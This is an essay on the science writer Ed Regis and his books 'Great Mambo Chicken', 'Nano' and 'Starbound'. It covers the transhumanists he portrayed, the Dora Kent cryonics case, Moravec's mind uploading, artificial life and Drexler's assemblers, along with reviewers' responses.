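# Ed Regis and His Portraits of the Transhumanists

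## Ed Regis and the making of "Great Mambo Chicken"

Ed Regis (born 1944) is an American philosopher turned science writer. His fourth book, "Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition: Science Slightly over the Edge" (1990), is comic reportage about engineers, computer scientists and enthusiasts who planned to settle space, rebuild the human body and escape death. Many of them shared the outlook now called transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The book's influential readers included the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to start the study of the dangers of advanced AI.

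The plans in the book rest on a few proposed technologies. Cryonics means preserving a legally dead person, or only the head, at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer; some reviewers in 1990 called it "downloading". Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build things molecule by molecule with programmable machines. Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, described the aim in *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) as "thorough control of the structure of matter". It also insisted on the adjective "molecular", because researchers had begun to use "nanotechnology" alone for almost anything done at the scale of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre.

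### A philosopher at Los Alamos

Regis grew up in Queens, New York, and went to high school in Brooklyn and college in the Bronx. He earned a doctorate in philosophy and taught at Howard University in Washington for about fifteen years, specializing in ethics. He edited two collections: "Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism" (1984), in which critics challenged Alan Gewirth's moral theory and Gewirth replied, and "Extraterrestrials" (1985), on science and alien intelligence. The first book he wrote himself, "Who Got Einstein's Office?" (1987), was about the scientists of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, including John von Neumann and Robert Oppenheimer. Its subtitle begins "Eccentricity and Genius", a phrase that also describes much of his later work.

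Regis told Ralph Whelan how he got from Gewirth to frozen heads. His account appeared in Cryonics (1990), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation then in Riverside, California. In the early 1980s he saw an episode of Carl Sagan's television series "Cosmos" that described a space ark, a starship so slow that its voyage would last four hundred years. Whole generations would live and die on board without having been asked. Regis wondered whether it could be moral to send people on such a trip, and he wrote a paper on the question, which he read at a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In *The Moral Status of the Trip* (2024), a chapter of his book "Starbound", he returns to the ark and doubts that such a voyage would succeed.

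At the same conference, Dave Criswell gave a talk on taking the Sun apart. Regis thought it was the stupidest idea he had ever heard, and he was livid that taxpayers were supporting it. Then Criswell sent him the paper, and the more Regis read, the more plausible the scheme looked. He offered an article to Omni, a popular magazine of science and science fiction that he already loved, and Omni bought it and printed it almost unchanged. By his own account, this got him into the writing business. Hachette Book Group's author page, *Edward Regis*, lists him as a frequent contributor to the magazine, and in 1995 Kirkus Reviews still called him an "Omni reporter".

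### The cast and the chicken

Regis's outline for his publisher contained nothing about cryonics. He came to the subject by accident on 7 January 1988, his forty-fourth birthday, while interviewing the rocket engineer Bob Truax. Truax blurted out that he would like to have his head frozen one day, when he had the money. The interview ran to a second day, and Regis saw in the newspaper that the authorities had taken a man, Mike Darwin of Alcor, into custody for cutting off the head of a woman, Dora Kent. Her case recurs throughout the book.

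Truax had built the steam-powered rocket in which the stuntman Evel Knievel tried to jump the Snake River Canyon, and he now wanted to put the first person into space in a private craft. Keith Henson had co-founded the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies. He also lectured on nanotechnology and had joined the cryonicists. Hans Moravec, who headed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to move human minds into machines. Regis also wrote about Drexler, the cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger, the physicists Freeman Dyson and Robert Forward, and many others. He told Whelan that he had met practically everybody except Knievel and the private rocket builder Lutz Kayser.

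These people were often involved in one another's projects. Truax had once belonged to a cryonics society, and Moravec gave a legal declaration for Alcor. Darwin and Whelan, who reviewed the book in the same issue of Cryonics, found Henson on so many pages that they proposed renaming it as his guided tour. Henson (1992), in *Cryonics background material available*, passed on to an online discussion group a review by the cryonicist Steve Bridge. Bridge credited Regis with being the first outside writer to understand that cryonics belongs to a larger subculture of people who want complete control over their own lives and follow that wish to its logical end. This may be the book's most lasting contribution, because a reader in 1990 could have learned about space colonies or frozen heads elsewhere, but could not easily have learned that the same few dozen people were behind both.

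The chickens of the title were real. Storey reprints the passage about them in *The Great Mambo Chicken*. In the 1970s Arthur Hamilton "Milt" Smith, a gravity specialist at the University of California at Davis, wanted to find out how humans would fare under stronger gravity. He used hens because they walk upright on two legs and have two limbs, the wings, that bear no load. He and his assistants put hundreds of them into a pair of eighteen-foot centrifuges and spun them at two and a half times normal gravity, day and night, for three to six months or more. They did this with twenty-three generations. Each time the birds came out with less fat and bigger extensor muscles, and their hearts pumped more blood. On treadmills and in wingbeating tests they could do three times the work of an ordinary hen. Regis announces the resulting bird in capital letters, like a fairground barker. The joke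 suits the book well enough, because Smith's experiment had taken an animal past the usual limits of its kind.

Regis called the spirit behind all this "fin-de-siècle hubristic mania". Reviewers liked the phrase but interpreted it differently. A blog review, *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition by Ed Regis* (2012), takes it to mean a desire for perfect knowledge and total control. Bridge read it as something close to praise. For the Greeks, hubris was the tragic pride of a man who thinks himself equal to the gods, but on Bridge's reading, Regis lets his subjects suggest that the pride may not be misplaced. Charles Oliver, in Reason's *Weird Science*, noticed that Regis refers to his subjects' arrogance several times, even though he appreciates them. Oliver also retells the best example of it, in which a scientist's five-year-old daughter accidentally sees him naked and asks whether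 God couldn't have made him better, and he goes off to work out which organs a redesigned human should keep.

### What the laws of physics permit

Regis told Whelan how he chose people for the book. He looked for those with the furthest-out ideas he could find, provided that none of the ideas broke a known law of nature. He wanted ideas "so far out that they're almost crackpot, but not quite", and he defined a crackpot as someone who proposes what established science forbids. By that definition, builders of perpetual motion machines are crackpots, because the second law of thermodynamics rules out their machines.

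The rule is hard to fault as a way of choosing the contents of a funny book. It also guards against the mistake Regis made at Los Alamos, when he took his own astonishment for evidence. But few ideas are physically impossible, and even Criswell's plan passes the test. A lighter star burns its fuel more slowly, so drawing matter off the Sun would prolong its life. Lifting one kilogram clear of the Sun's surface takes about 190 billion joules (the gravitational constant times the Sun's mass, divided by its radius). At that rate, removing a tenth of the Sun would take all the energy the Sun radiates in roughly three million years, captured without loss. This would break no law of nature, and three million years is short compared with the five billion or so that the Sun has left. Still, Regis's first question, why taxpayers should support this kind of thing, was a fair one, and showing that the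 physics works does not answer it.

Cryonics passes the test because repairing a frozen brain would not violate the laws of physics. Its main question, whether enough of a person's memory and character survives the freezing, is biological, and nobody could answer it in 1990.

The rule does not help at all with artificial life. Dave Jefferson, one of the researchers in the book, wrote programs in which populations of simulated foxes, rabbits and grass multiplied and evolved. He claimed that the population was alive, though not any single rabbit. His grounds were that a population grows, adapts, reproduces and evolves, and that any reasonable definition of life will fit some program or other. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, quotes this passage from Regis alongside an objection by Steve Talbott, one of its own editors. Talbott accepts that such researchers may explore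 the possibilities of a piece of logic, but objects that they then come to think of the computations as things. Two people could agree about every instruction the computer carries out and still disagree about whether the population is alive, so no law of physics will settle the question. It is a philosophical question, and Regis returned to it in his 2008 book "What Is Life?".

Travel into the past was the one idea in the book that Regis refused to believe. He granted that it might break no physical law and appealed instead to "the laws of what you might call metaphysics". When Whelan pressed him, he said that causality was part of his reason, but that more fundamentally he just could not believe it. The book still includes time machines, and the publisher's description on Goodreads' *Great Mambo Chicken And The Transhuman Condition* page advertises them. So his rule let in something he thought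 impossible. Serious arguments about causality and time travel exist, but his answer to Whelan looks more like the gut reaction he had learned to distrust in Criswell's case.

Regis said he had no problem believing that everything else "will work, or could happen, or is possible". These three claims differ greatly in strength. Someone can say that cryonics is possible, which commits them to almost nothing, without predicting that medicine will advance far enough and that several generations of caretakers will be patient enough for it to work. Regis did not say which claim he meant for which idea.

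Regis was much plainer about his own wishes. He described himself as a rather conventional, conservative man. He did not want to go to Mars, or to become a computer, a computer program or a "bush robot", Moravec's design for a body whose limbs branch repeatedly into ever finer fingers. He was more or less satisfied with his body and with life on his small farm in the mountains. But he thought the body could be improved, wanted to live much longer than nature was likely to allow, and favoured life extension "to some degree". He also wanted to be around to see whether cryonics worked. He joked that the great obstacle to signing up was the forms, because Alcor had a booklet called "Signing Up Made Simple", and if it takes a booklet, it isn't simple. He admitted that he had prepared this answer for radio and television interviewers, so we can learn little from it about how likely he thought cryonics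 was to work.

All this makes "skeptic" an awkward word for Regis. In the online discussion of 1992, a reader, Stephen Morris, recommended the cryonics part of the book to anyone who wanted a skeptical and rather funny account. Henson replied that Regis did not think cryonics was for him but had no doubt that the cryonicists were serious about it. Neither man was quite right. A skeptic usually doubts that something works, but Regis mostly doubted that he would want it. Henson's defence is also weaker than it sounds, since people can be serious and wrong. Regis's refusals are perhaps the most trustworthy part of the interview, because he was talking to Alcor's own magazine and had every reason to be polite about Alcor's hopes, yet he said "I do not want to be a bush robot", which its readers would not have liked to hear.

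### Reviewers and subjects

Reviewers almost all agreed on the book's tone. Publishers Weekly, in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, called it "hilarious but nevertheless sympathetic". The technology writer Howard Rheingold, in *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, compared Regis to an anthropologist visiting the parts of American life where people discuss homebrew space travel over dinner, and judged him "often funny but never condescending". Rheingold was close to the subject himself. He wrote that the Whole Earth Review and the catalogues that preceded it had been spreading these ideas for years, under the motto that we are as gods and might as well get good at it.

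Oliver, an assistant editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, liked the people but had doubts about the talk, which he compared to medieval theologians debating how many angels could dance on the head of a pin. Tiny robots that repair damaged cells could of course repair damaged cells, he objected, but where would the robots come from? His complaint applies to the selection rule, which considers only whether a thing could exist, not how anyone would get there. But Drexler's circle was addressing that question through the Foresight Institute, whose newsletter covered possible methods in the autumn the book came out. It reported laboratory methods for evolving molecules that stick to a chosen target, and Ted Kaehler, on leave from Apple, described a computer catalogue of molecular brackets for holding the parts of a future machine in place. This work was at least an attempt at a first step,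 though none of it amounted to a robot that could mend a cell. Regis seems to have passed over most of it; Kirkus Reviews later remarked that he had only "glanced at" nanotechnology in 1990.

Oliver's verdict that these people were at worst "harmless eccentrics" is less convincing than his objection. He based it on the fact that, as far as he could tell, none of them wanted to use government to force a utopia on anyone. But a few paragraphs earlier he had joked that Drexler's robots, without safeguards, would go on turning matter into beef until the universe was one giant rump roast. If the machines could do anything like that, they would be dangerous whether or not their inventors used government.

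More hard-headed readings came later. About two decades after the book appeared, The New Atlantis recommended it to anyone interested in the history and sociology of transhumanism. The review saw Tom Wolfe's influence in the prose and found Regis, like Wolfe, broadly sympathetic to his subjects even as he gently exposed their foibles. It said that serious criticism of their excesses took up "a few pages here and there". A commenter on the post, who had been part of the Southern California scene in the late 1980s, had hoped for a satire and complained instead that the book was too serious. In Britain, The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* treats it simply as the comic first act of a story about people who expect technology to defeat death.

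Nobody was happier with the book than Alcor. Darwin and Whelan told readers of Cryonics that it was irresistible. They praised its accuracy and the trouble Regis had taken, which included attending Alcor's conferences and reading their magazine "for several years". That count is generous if he first looked into cryonics in January 1988. Bridge, who had come to think that nobody could be both funny and accurate on these subjects, told everyone to buy a copy. His only criticism, made as a joke, was that Regis has Henson thinking something to himself, when Henson had never kept a thought to himself.

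The reviewers' delight is good evidence that the book portrayed Alcor's people accurately, since they recognised themselves in it and were the best judges available of what they had said, done and believed. It is not evidence about whether cryonics works, and the reviewers were hardly impartial. Darwin was a character in the book, he and Whelan predicted that it would be good for cryonics, and Bridge hoped that strong sales would bring in like-minded people. They had also been expecting worse, since other writers had covered the Kent case with what the reviewers called "cheap shots and petty viciousness".

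Regis's subjects probably liked his portrait of them partly because it was accurate and partly because it left out some of their flaws. Oliver and the New Atlantis both wished that someone had pressed the visionaries harder, though they otherwise had little in common. Oliver had a soft spot for private rocketry, while the New Atlantis published Talbott's attack on artificial life. Darwin and Whelan also noticed the leniency, but they liked it. As they paraphrased Regis's attitude, his subjects looked nuts to him but might not be, and they considered that progress after the coverage they were used to.

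## Frozen heads and uploaded minds in "Great Mambo Chicken"

Regis opens the book with Saul Kent, a longtime cryonics activist who had Alcor's team remove and freeze his mother's head in the hope that medicine would one day restore her health and perhaps her youth. Dora Kent was an 83-year-old retired dressmaker who had been mostly bedridden for years. On 9 December 1987, when she had pneumonia and seemed close to death, her son moved her from a nursing home to Alcor's building in Riverside so that the team could start as soon as her heart stopped. She died there on 11 December. The doctor who was supposed to pronounce her dead was absent. According to the chronology in Cryonics (1988), the team misunderstood the county's rule about a "physician in attendance" and went ahead without him.

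The doctor, Steve Harris, signed a death certificate afterwards. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Investigators Believe Woman Was Dead Before Decapitation*, that he had examined her the day before she died and had relied on Alcor's staff for the rest. County health officials rejected the certificate and passed the case to the coroner, Ray Carrillo. His office examined the headless body and at first attributed the death to pneumonia. In January it changed the finding to homicide because the body had distributed and broken down barbiturates, which suggested that someone had given her the drugs while she was alive. Alcor replied in *Dora Kent* (1988) that it gave barbiturates only after legal death, to reduce the brain's needs. Its team then kept her blood moving with chest compressions and a heart-lung machine, so her body could have distributed and broken down the drugs after legal death.

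Curt Hinman, the deputy district attorney, asked why anyone would give a sedative to a dead woman, and whether she was really dead if the purpose was to stop her from reviving. Alcor put this down to ignorance and pointed out that nobody was meant to resuscitate her. But the question was better than Alcor allowed, because cryonicists themselves believe that a person whose heart has just stopped may still be saved despite being legally dead, which is why they hurry.

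### The raids and the jokes

On 7 January 1988 the coroner's deputies came to Alcor with a warrant for the head. Mike Darwin told them it was not there and he did not know where it was. By Alcor's count the deputies handcuffed six people and took them to the county jail, although an Associated Press report reprinted in Cryonics (1992) gives the number as four. The deputies released everyone the same day. Five days later they returned with campus police from the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), who suspected Alcor of stealing hospital equipment, and searched the place for thirty hours. They took all eight computers and the tapes from an answering machine.

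A judge temporarily barred the coroner from thawing any of Alcor's patients, and on 1 February he extended the order. In November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Probe of Woman's Death Goes Forward* (1988), Carrillo agreed to leave Dora Kent and eight other frozen people alone, and Saul Kent dropped a claim for $25,600 in legal fees. Prosecutors kept investigating for some time but never charged anyone. In 1991 the six people who had spent the day in handcuffs settled for about $90,000, which they shared with their lawyers. By then voters had removed Carrillo from office, and Jerry Leaf, the Alcor member who had performed the surgery, had lost his research job at UCLA.

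In a related dispute with the state health department, a California appeal court said in 1992 that it had no opinion on whether cryonics works. State lawyers had asked whose identity a revived head would have if someone attached it to a new body. The judges left such questions to future officials, who they trusted would be "far wiser than we".

The press had made fun of Alcor, as the Time headline *How Mama Lost Her Head* suggests. Regis found at least as much to laugh at in the coroner's office. Darwin and Whelan were delighted that he included "Tissuegate", a scandal in which the office had let employees cut up corpses on a picnic bench in their back yard. The new owners of the house found buckets and bags of body parts when they moved in. Henson also remarked on how much humour the coroner's staff had supplied. Regis mostly let the cryonicists talk. Reason quotes one whose plan was to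 put a frozen head in a bucket of tiny machines and let it grow a new body from the neck down.

The picnic bench has no bearing on whether a doctor should have been present when Dora Kent died, though the contrast is funny and makes Alcor look like the more careful handler of the dead. The county would have failed at its job if it had ignored a death like hers, whether or not the raids that followed were justified.

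### What the cold has to keep

The reasoning that led Saul Kent to Riverside was that a person's memories and character depend on the brain's physical structure, above all on which cells connect to which and how strongly, and that freezing the brain soon after death preserves enough of that structure. Chemical change practically stops at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196°C, so the patient can wait for centuries. Eventually, the argument goes, someone will have the technology to repair the brain, or to read its contents and run them on a machine. If all this is right, Alcor needs to keep only the head.

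The premise about brain structure is fairly well supported. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake up with their memories, so long-term memory cannot consist of that activity alone. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote in his declaration for Alcor, reprinted in Cryonics Archive's *Scientist Declarations on Cryonics*, that the technology might take decades or centuries to develop, but that this mattered little to a patient in liquid nitrogen. However, an organisation has to keep replenishing the nitrogen for all that time, and an earlier Californian group let as many as nine of its patients thaw and decompose.

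The weakest premise is that freezing preserves enough of the brain. James Lewis, a molecular biologist who also supported Alcor, conceded in his own declaration that the freezing methods of the day damaged the brain too much for it to function after thawing. He argued that machines able to rearrange matter atom by atom could repair the damage, and that no known physical law rules out such machines. He called cryonics a "rational gamble".

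In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), an attack on a proposal to slice and scan brains, the biologist P. Z. Myers explained how quickly tissue deteriorates. He had prepared zebrafish brains, a few tenths of a millimetre long, for the electron microscope. Even in small specimens, strong chemical fixatives take hundreds of milliseconds to work, and the tissue degenerates in that time. Slamming a specimen against a block cooled with liquid helium freezes it in a tenth of a millisecond, but the quality still varies, and the method is for single layers of cells. A human head is far larger, and usually comes from someone who had been ill for some time.

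Cryonicists can answer that Myers sets the standard too high. The tissue doesn't have to look alive, as long as a clever enough investigator could work out how it used to look. A patient person can reassemble a shredded letter, but not one that has burned to ash. This is a good reply, but it also shows the limits of Lewis's reply. A machine that can place every atom precisely still needs information about where the atoms should go, and if two different memories leave the same debris after freezing, no machine can recover which one was there. In 1988 nobody could read a memory out of any brain, so nobody could say whether the brains Alcor was storing still held enough information to recover their memories.

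In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle later put the chance of success at 85 per cent or higher. He cited evidence that simple animals keep their memories through vitrification, which uses high concentrations of antifreeze so that tissue hardens like glass instead of forming ice. But his figure is conditional on good preservation, a future that is not dystopian, and molecular nanotechnology and the means of revival arriving more or less on schedule.

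### Moravec's robot surgeon

Hans Moravec also gave Alcor a declaration, which connected the book's two main subjects. He listed ways future doctors might restore a frozen patient, including microsurgery, engineered microbes, tiny robots and "reading out the essential contents of a brain into a working computer model". He said the result would be an artificial brain, comparable to an artificial heart. This helped Alcor because a patient's brain might still be readable even if no one could thaw the patient successfully. According to Cryonics Archive, Moravec expressed no interest in being frozen himself.

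Moravec's best-known account of uploading is in "Mind Children" (1988), which he adapted as *After Life* (1989). The patient lies in an operating theatre, fully conscious, with the skull open. A robot surgeon lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments map the chemistry of the top layer and record the signals between its cells, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and surgeon and patient compare the outputs until they match almost perfectly. The patient then gets a button that, while pressed, makes electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws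 the hand, the abandoned body dies in spasms, and the patient wakes in a new body, in a style and colour of their choice.

The button is ingenious salesmanship, but it tests less than it seems to. If the program sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, will behave as before, so the patient will report no difference whether or not anything has been lost. A match over a few minutes also doesn't show whether the program would learn and change over the years as the tissue would have.

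In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec had already answered the worry that the machine would be only a copy. He said this worry rests on "body identity", the view that a person is the stuff of a particular body. He argued instead for "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence printed in thousands of books, which is still one message and survives until the last copy and the last memory of it are gone. He accepted that copies would diverge as they had different experiences. He thought that if a machine makes two of you and someone destroys one immediately, nobody has died, but that destroying one after a year of separate lives is murder.

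Mind Matters (2025) raises the old objection with a man called Smith who ends up as three indistinguishable Smiths. All three have the pattern, yet one person cannot be in three places. Moravec would probably not have been troubled by this, at least at the moment of copying, because his printed sentence can be in three places. The year of separate lives is harder for him. If the original is the same person as each copy, then the copies are the same person as each other, but by his own account they become two. He could say that what matters is having a successor with one's memories and character, even if the successor is not strictly oneself. But he wanted more than that, a way for "you and I, personally" to share in the future.

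Philosophers still disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Mark Walker argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that they would. Clas Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that we could survive gradual replacement but not a scan followed by a copy. Weber's view is more favorable to the robot surgeon's procedure, which requires a living, conscious patient, than to Alcor's frozen heads. A frozen brain has no activity for a simulation to match, so someone would have to scan it and start the program afterwards, which Weber thinks we would not survive.

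### A billion fingers

Moravec wanted to upload people because he expected machines to overtake them. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines while they explained their discoveries to us in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, since neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and even an improved human would be "a second-rate kind of robot".

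Moravec based his timetable on the retina. Its million output cells each report about ten results a second, and a computer needed at least a hundred instructions to produce each result, so matching the retina would take at least a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the brain. Computing was becoming a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second by 2002, so his forecast of raw speed was a little cautious. But his factor of 10,000 was a guess, and computer speed does not solve the problem of how to scan a brain.

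The bush robot, which Regis firmly declined to become, extends the branching design of the surgeon's hand as far as it can go. In *Robot Bushes*, Moravec starts with a metre-long stem that branches repeatedly. Thirty doublings give about a billion fingers, each a thousandth of a millimetre long and able to move a million times a second. Fifty give a million billion, each a nanometre long, though he allowed that exotic physical effects might slow them down. The design is attractive because engineers could begin with a few levels of branching and add more as their tools improved. He later called the bush robot the "ultimate in physical bodies" in *The Age of Robots* (1998).

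The novelist and poet Brad Leithauser reviewed "Mind Children" for The New Yorker in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989). He called the book a tonic but complained that Moravec took for granted the most disputed point, that a machine can duplicate everything a mind does. Leithauser noticed that Moravec first put the robots' "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks but soon dropped the marks. He also suspected that mortality shapes us so deeply that a deathless human would not be human, in which case humans would become extinct by becoming immortal.

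Moravec's own forecast gives that suspicion some support. He expected uploaded people to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences. Eventually they would be temporary combinations of fragments in a civilisation spreading outward from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind". But if a person survives uploading because a person is a pattern, as Moravec argued, then someone whose pattern has been shuffled into everyone else's has not survived.

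Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, held similar views. The two reviews in Cryonics and the one in The New Atlantis do not name him among the many people in Regis's book, so his part in it was probably small. His statement that we will eventually replace our brains entirely comes from *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article published in 1994, four years after the book.

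### Rabbits at Los Alamos

In 1987 researchers met at Los Alamos to discuss artificial life. Regis reported on the meeting, where many participants believed their programs were in some sense alive. The reviewer for The New Atlantis observed that some free screensavers have since become more advanced than those programs.

Dave Jefferson's case for his population of simulated rabbits rested on definitions. He offered, as one example of a reasonable definition, an "energetically open system" that adapts to its surroundings and makes copies of itself with variations. The rabbits adapt and leave variant copies, but it is doubtful that they are energetically open, because the computer draws the electricity and the rabbits consume a number that Jefferson called grass. His own example therefore does not clearly support him unless simulated energy counts as energy, which is very close to the point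 in dispute.

Steve Talbott's deeper complaint was that artificial-life researchers were strikingly casual about observing the world. He granted that scientists have often worked out mathematics before finding a use for it, but somebody always had to find that use by observation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who learns about evolution only from programs written to evolve. It has less force against Moravec's surgeon, who checks every layer of the simulation against the living tissue before removing anything. But Moravec also has to show that a particular person continues, whereas Jefferson needed only a population that met a definition.

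### Preserved brains since then

Methods of preservation have improved since Alcor froze Dora Kent. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth (2015), in a personal response to an article in MIT Technology Review, argued that one of them, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, should answer the objection that freezing turns a brain to mush. Technicians first fix the tissue chemically and then cool it, and the connections between cells remain visible under an electron microscope. The fixative rules out any ordinary revival, so a brain treated this way is meant to be read instead, as in the last item on Moravec's list.

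Reading a frozen brain is still far off. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume. The team had also recorded tens of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse was alive and watching videos, which helped them relate the wiring to what the cells do, but nobody can make such a recording from a frozen head.

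In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain preservation. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories are held mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but they did not agree on which details of the structure matter. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a working emulation was around 40 per cent. Most of Regis's readers in 1990 would have guessed a much lower figure. The odds are presumably worse for Dora Kent, because Alcor froze her before it had vitrification.

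## Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and starships: "Nano", "Regenesis" and "Starbound"

Eric Drexler was a secondary figure in "Great Mambo Chicken". Five years later Regis devoted a whole book to him, "Nano: The Emerging Science of Nanotechnology" (1995), and this time some reviewers lost patience with the author.

### A box that makes beef

Drexler's plan depends on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that positions reactive molecules to build products, including copies of itself. In a passage of "Engines of Creation" (1986) that Freitas and Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he pictured a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, which triggers the arm to move and change tools. Conveyors bring in energy and small groups of atoms. The arm holds each group against the unfinished product, and a chemical reaction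 bonds it in place.

Regis liked to explain this with food. "Great Mambo Chicken" describes a box that turns dirt, straw or grass clippings into fresh beef. He used the example again in Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, an article adapted from "Nano", where the box is the size of a microwave oven, takes two hours and also accepts old bicycle tires. Regis admitted that this sounded incredible, but said the same of the fact that cattle make beef from grass, air, water and sunlight. The comparison is fair in that grass can become beef, but cattle don't use a robot arm to make it.

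Drexler estimated that the parts of a complete self-copying system would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. If the system places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for thirty-six rounds of copying. Because the copies also copy themselves, the number doubles each round, and one machine becomes 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736.

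Regis wrote of "billions" of assemblers turning out beef, but even 69 billion would be far too few. A kilogram of beef contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so 69 billion assemblers, each placing a million atoms a second, would need more than forty years to make that much. After five more hours of doubling, there would be enough assemblers to do it in under two hours, and together they would weigh only about a third of a kilogram. Drexler's machines had to copy themselves because otherwise they could not make beef, or anything else, cheaply.

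The same calculation explains the fear of assemblers. After about eighteen hours they would weigh a ton, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler knew that the chemicals would run out long before then. Slower copying would only delay the problem. At a tenth of the speed, the assemblers would still weigh a ton in about a week. A lack of raw materials or energy stops the growth, so the dangerous replicator is one that can use whatever is available outdoors. Drexler called the result "grey goo".

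Charles Oliver's joke in Reason about the universe ending up as a giant rump roast seems to be his own, since it comes after his quotation of Regis's description of the box. The worry behind it is Drexler's. The universe couldn't become beef, because most of its ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium and beef needs carbon and nitrogen, but a planet covered in plants and animals has plenty of both.

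### From Feynman's talk to the Senate

"Nano" tells Drexler's story as a vindication. According to the reviewer in Caltech's *Books*, Drexler was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he conceived of a molecular computer and then of a machine that could make anything. In 1979 he discovered to his chagrin that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated him in a December 1959 talk called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". In *Nano!*, a review for the science fiction journal Vector, Bisson considered Drexler's motive central to the book. Regis repeatedly returns to "The Limits to Growth", the Club of Rome's gloomy forecast of 1972, and to Drexler's wish to save the world from stasis and decay.

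On 26 June 1992 Drexler arrived alone at a Senate office building with fifty copies of his testimony on nanotechnology in a cardboard box. Al Gore, who chaired the subcommittee and would be Bill Clinton's running mate within days, asked him when it would all happen. Drexler hated the question, but he answered that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. Regis took this to mean that poverty, disease and physical labour could be over by 2007. The press reported none of the testimony, and a Time editor explained that the magazine only covered things that actually happen.

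Regis's strongest argument is Feynman. He asks why skeptics were still calling it science fiction to move atoms one by one when a Nobel laureate had said in 1959 that people could do it. Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, looked for the talk's influence and found little. He counted three citations in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. Eight leading researchers, including both inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, told him that the talk had not influenced their work. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) adds that Feynman admitted five times that he did not know how to do something, while insisting that it broke no law of physics. Regis had used almost exactly this rule to choose people for "Great Mambo Chicken", and it has the same weakness here. Feynman's word was good evidence that nature does not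 forbid arranging atoms, but he had not designed an assembler and could not say whether one would work.

Regis also emphasized a 1989 experiment at IBM, in which researchers dragged thirty-five xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell the company's name. The experiment refuted the idea that nobody could hold an atom still. But the researchers moved the atoms using weak attractive forces, and xenon hardly reacts with anything. An assembler has to make and break strong chemical bonds, and the serious objections concerned that task. Regis conceded that the experiment was "primitive stuff" compared with Drexler's plans.

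### Saints, dinosaurs and a cult

In *Drexler* (Times Higher Education, 1995), the Oxford physical chemist Peter Atkins called *Nano* an "uncritical hagiography" and was confident that Regis was not writing tongue in cheek. Atkins objected that Regis supported the assembler with examples of devices that work on entirely different principles. He also objected that whenever a part looked too reactive or too wobbly, Regis simply expected chemists to tame it or strengthen its bonds. The Kirkus review, also titled *Nano*, agreed that Regis "all but canonizes Drexler" and said he makes the doubters look like dinosaurs. Hyde, in *Under The Microscope*, found the book lucid but "clearly partisan", and said the critics in it often served as straw men.

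Other readers saw the book differently. Bisson thought that Regis gave Drexler's critics a proper hearing and used their objections to argue for more research. Cliff Lampe, reviewing it for the technology site Slashdot, stressed its comparison of Drexler's movement with a cult, which would be unexpected in a hagiography. Both readings can be right, since a writer can admire a leader and still find his followers odd. Garfinkel (1990) had already made the comparison in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, describing a "cult of Nanotechnology" that grew out of an MIT student group. Its members assumed that some version of the machines would work and moved straight to discussing what to do with them.

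The Reason article mostly supports Atkins. The Stanford engineer Calvin Quate says that Drexler is "too far out" and the Princeton chemist Kurt Mislow that nanotechnology "turns me off", but neither gives a reason. Regis supplies reasons himself in a few lines (quantum uncertainty, jostling molecules, friction) before he turns to Feynman. Atkins also called Regis Drexler's publicity agent, but a publicity agent would not have asked a psychologist whether nanotechnology would make people miserable. The psychologist, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied happiness, told Regis that it would, because people get depressed without challenges. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer couldn't imagine that and said that enormous affluence was a risk he would be willing to take. Regis was more frightened of nanotechnology going right than of it going wrong, but he left open whether it would make people miserable.

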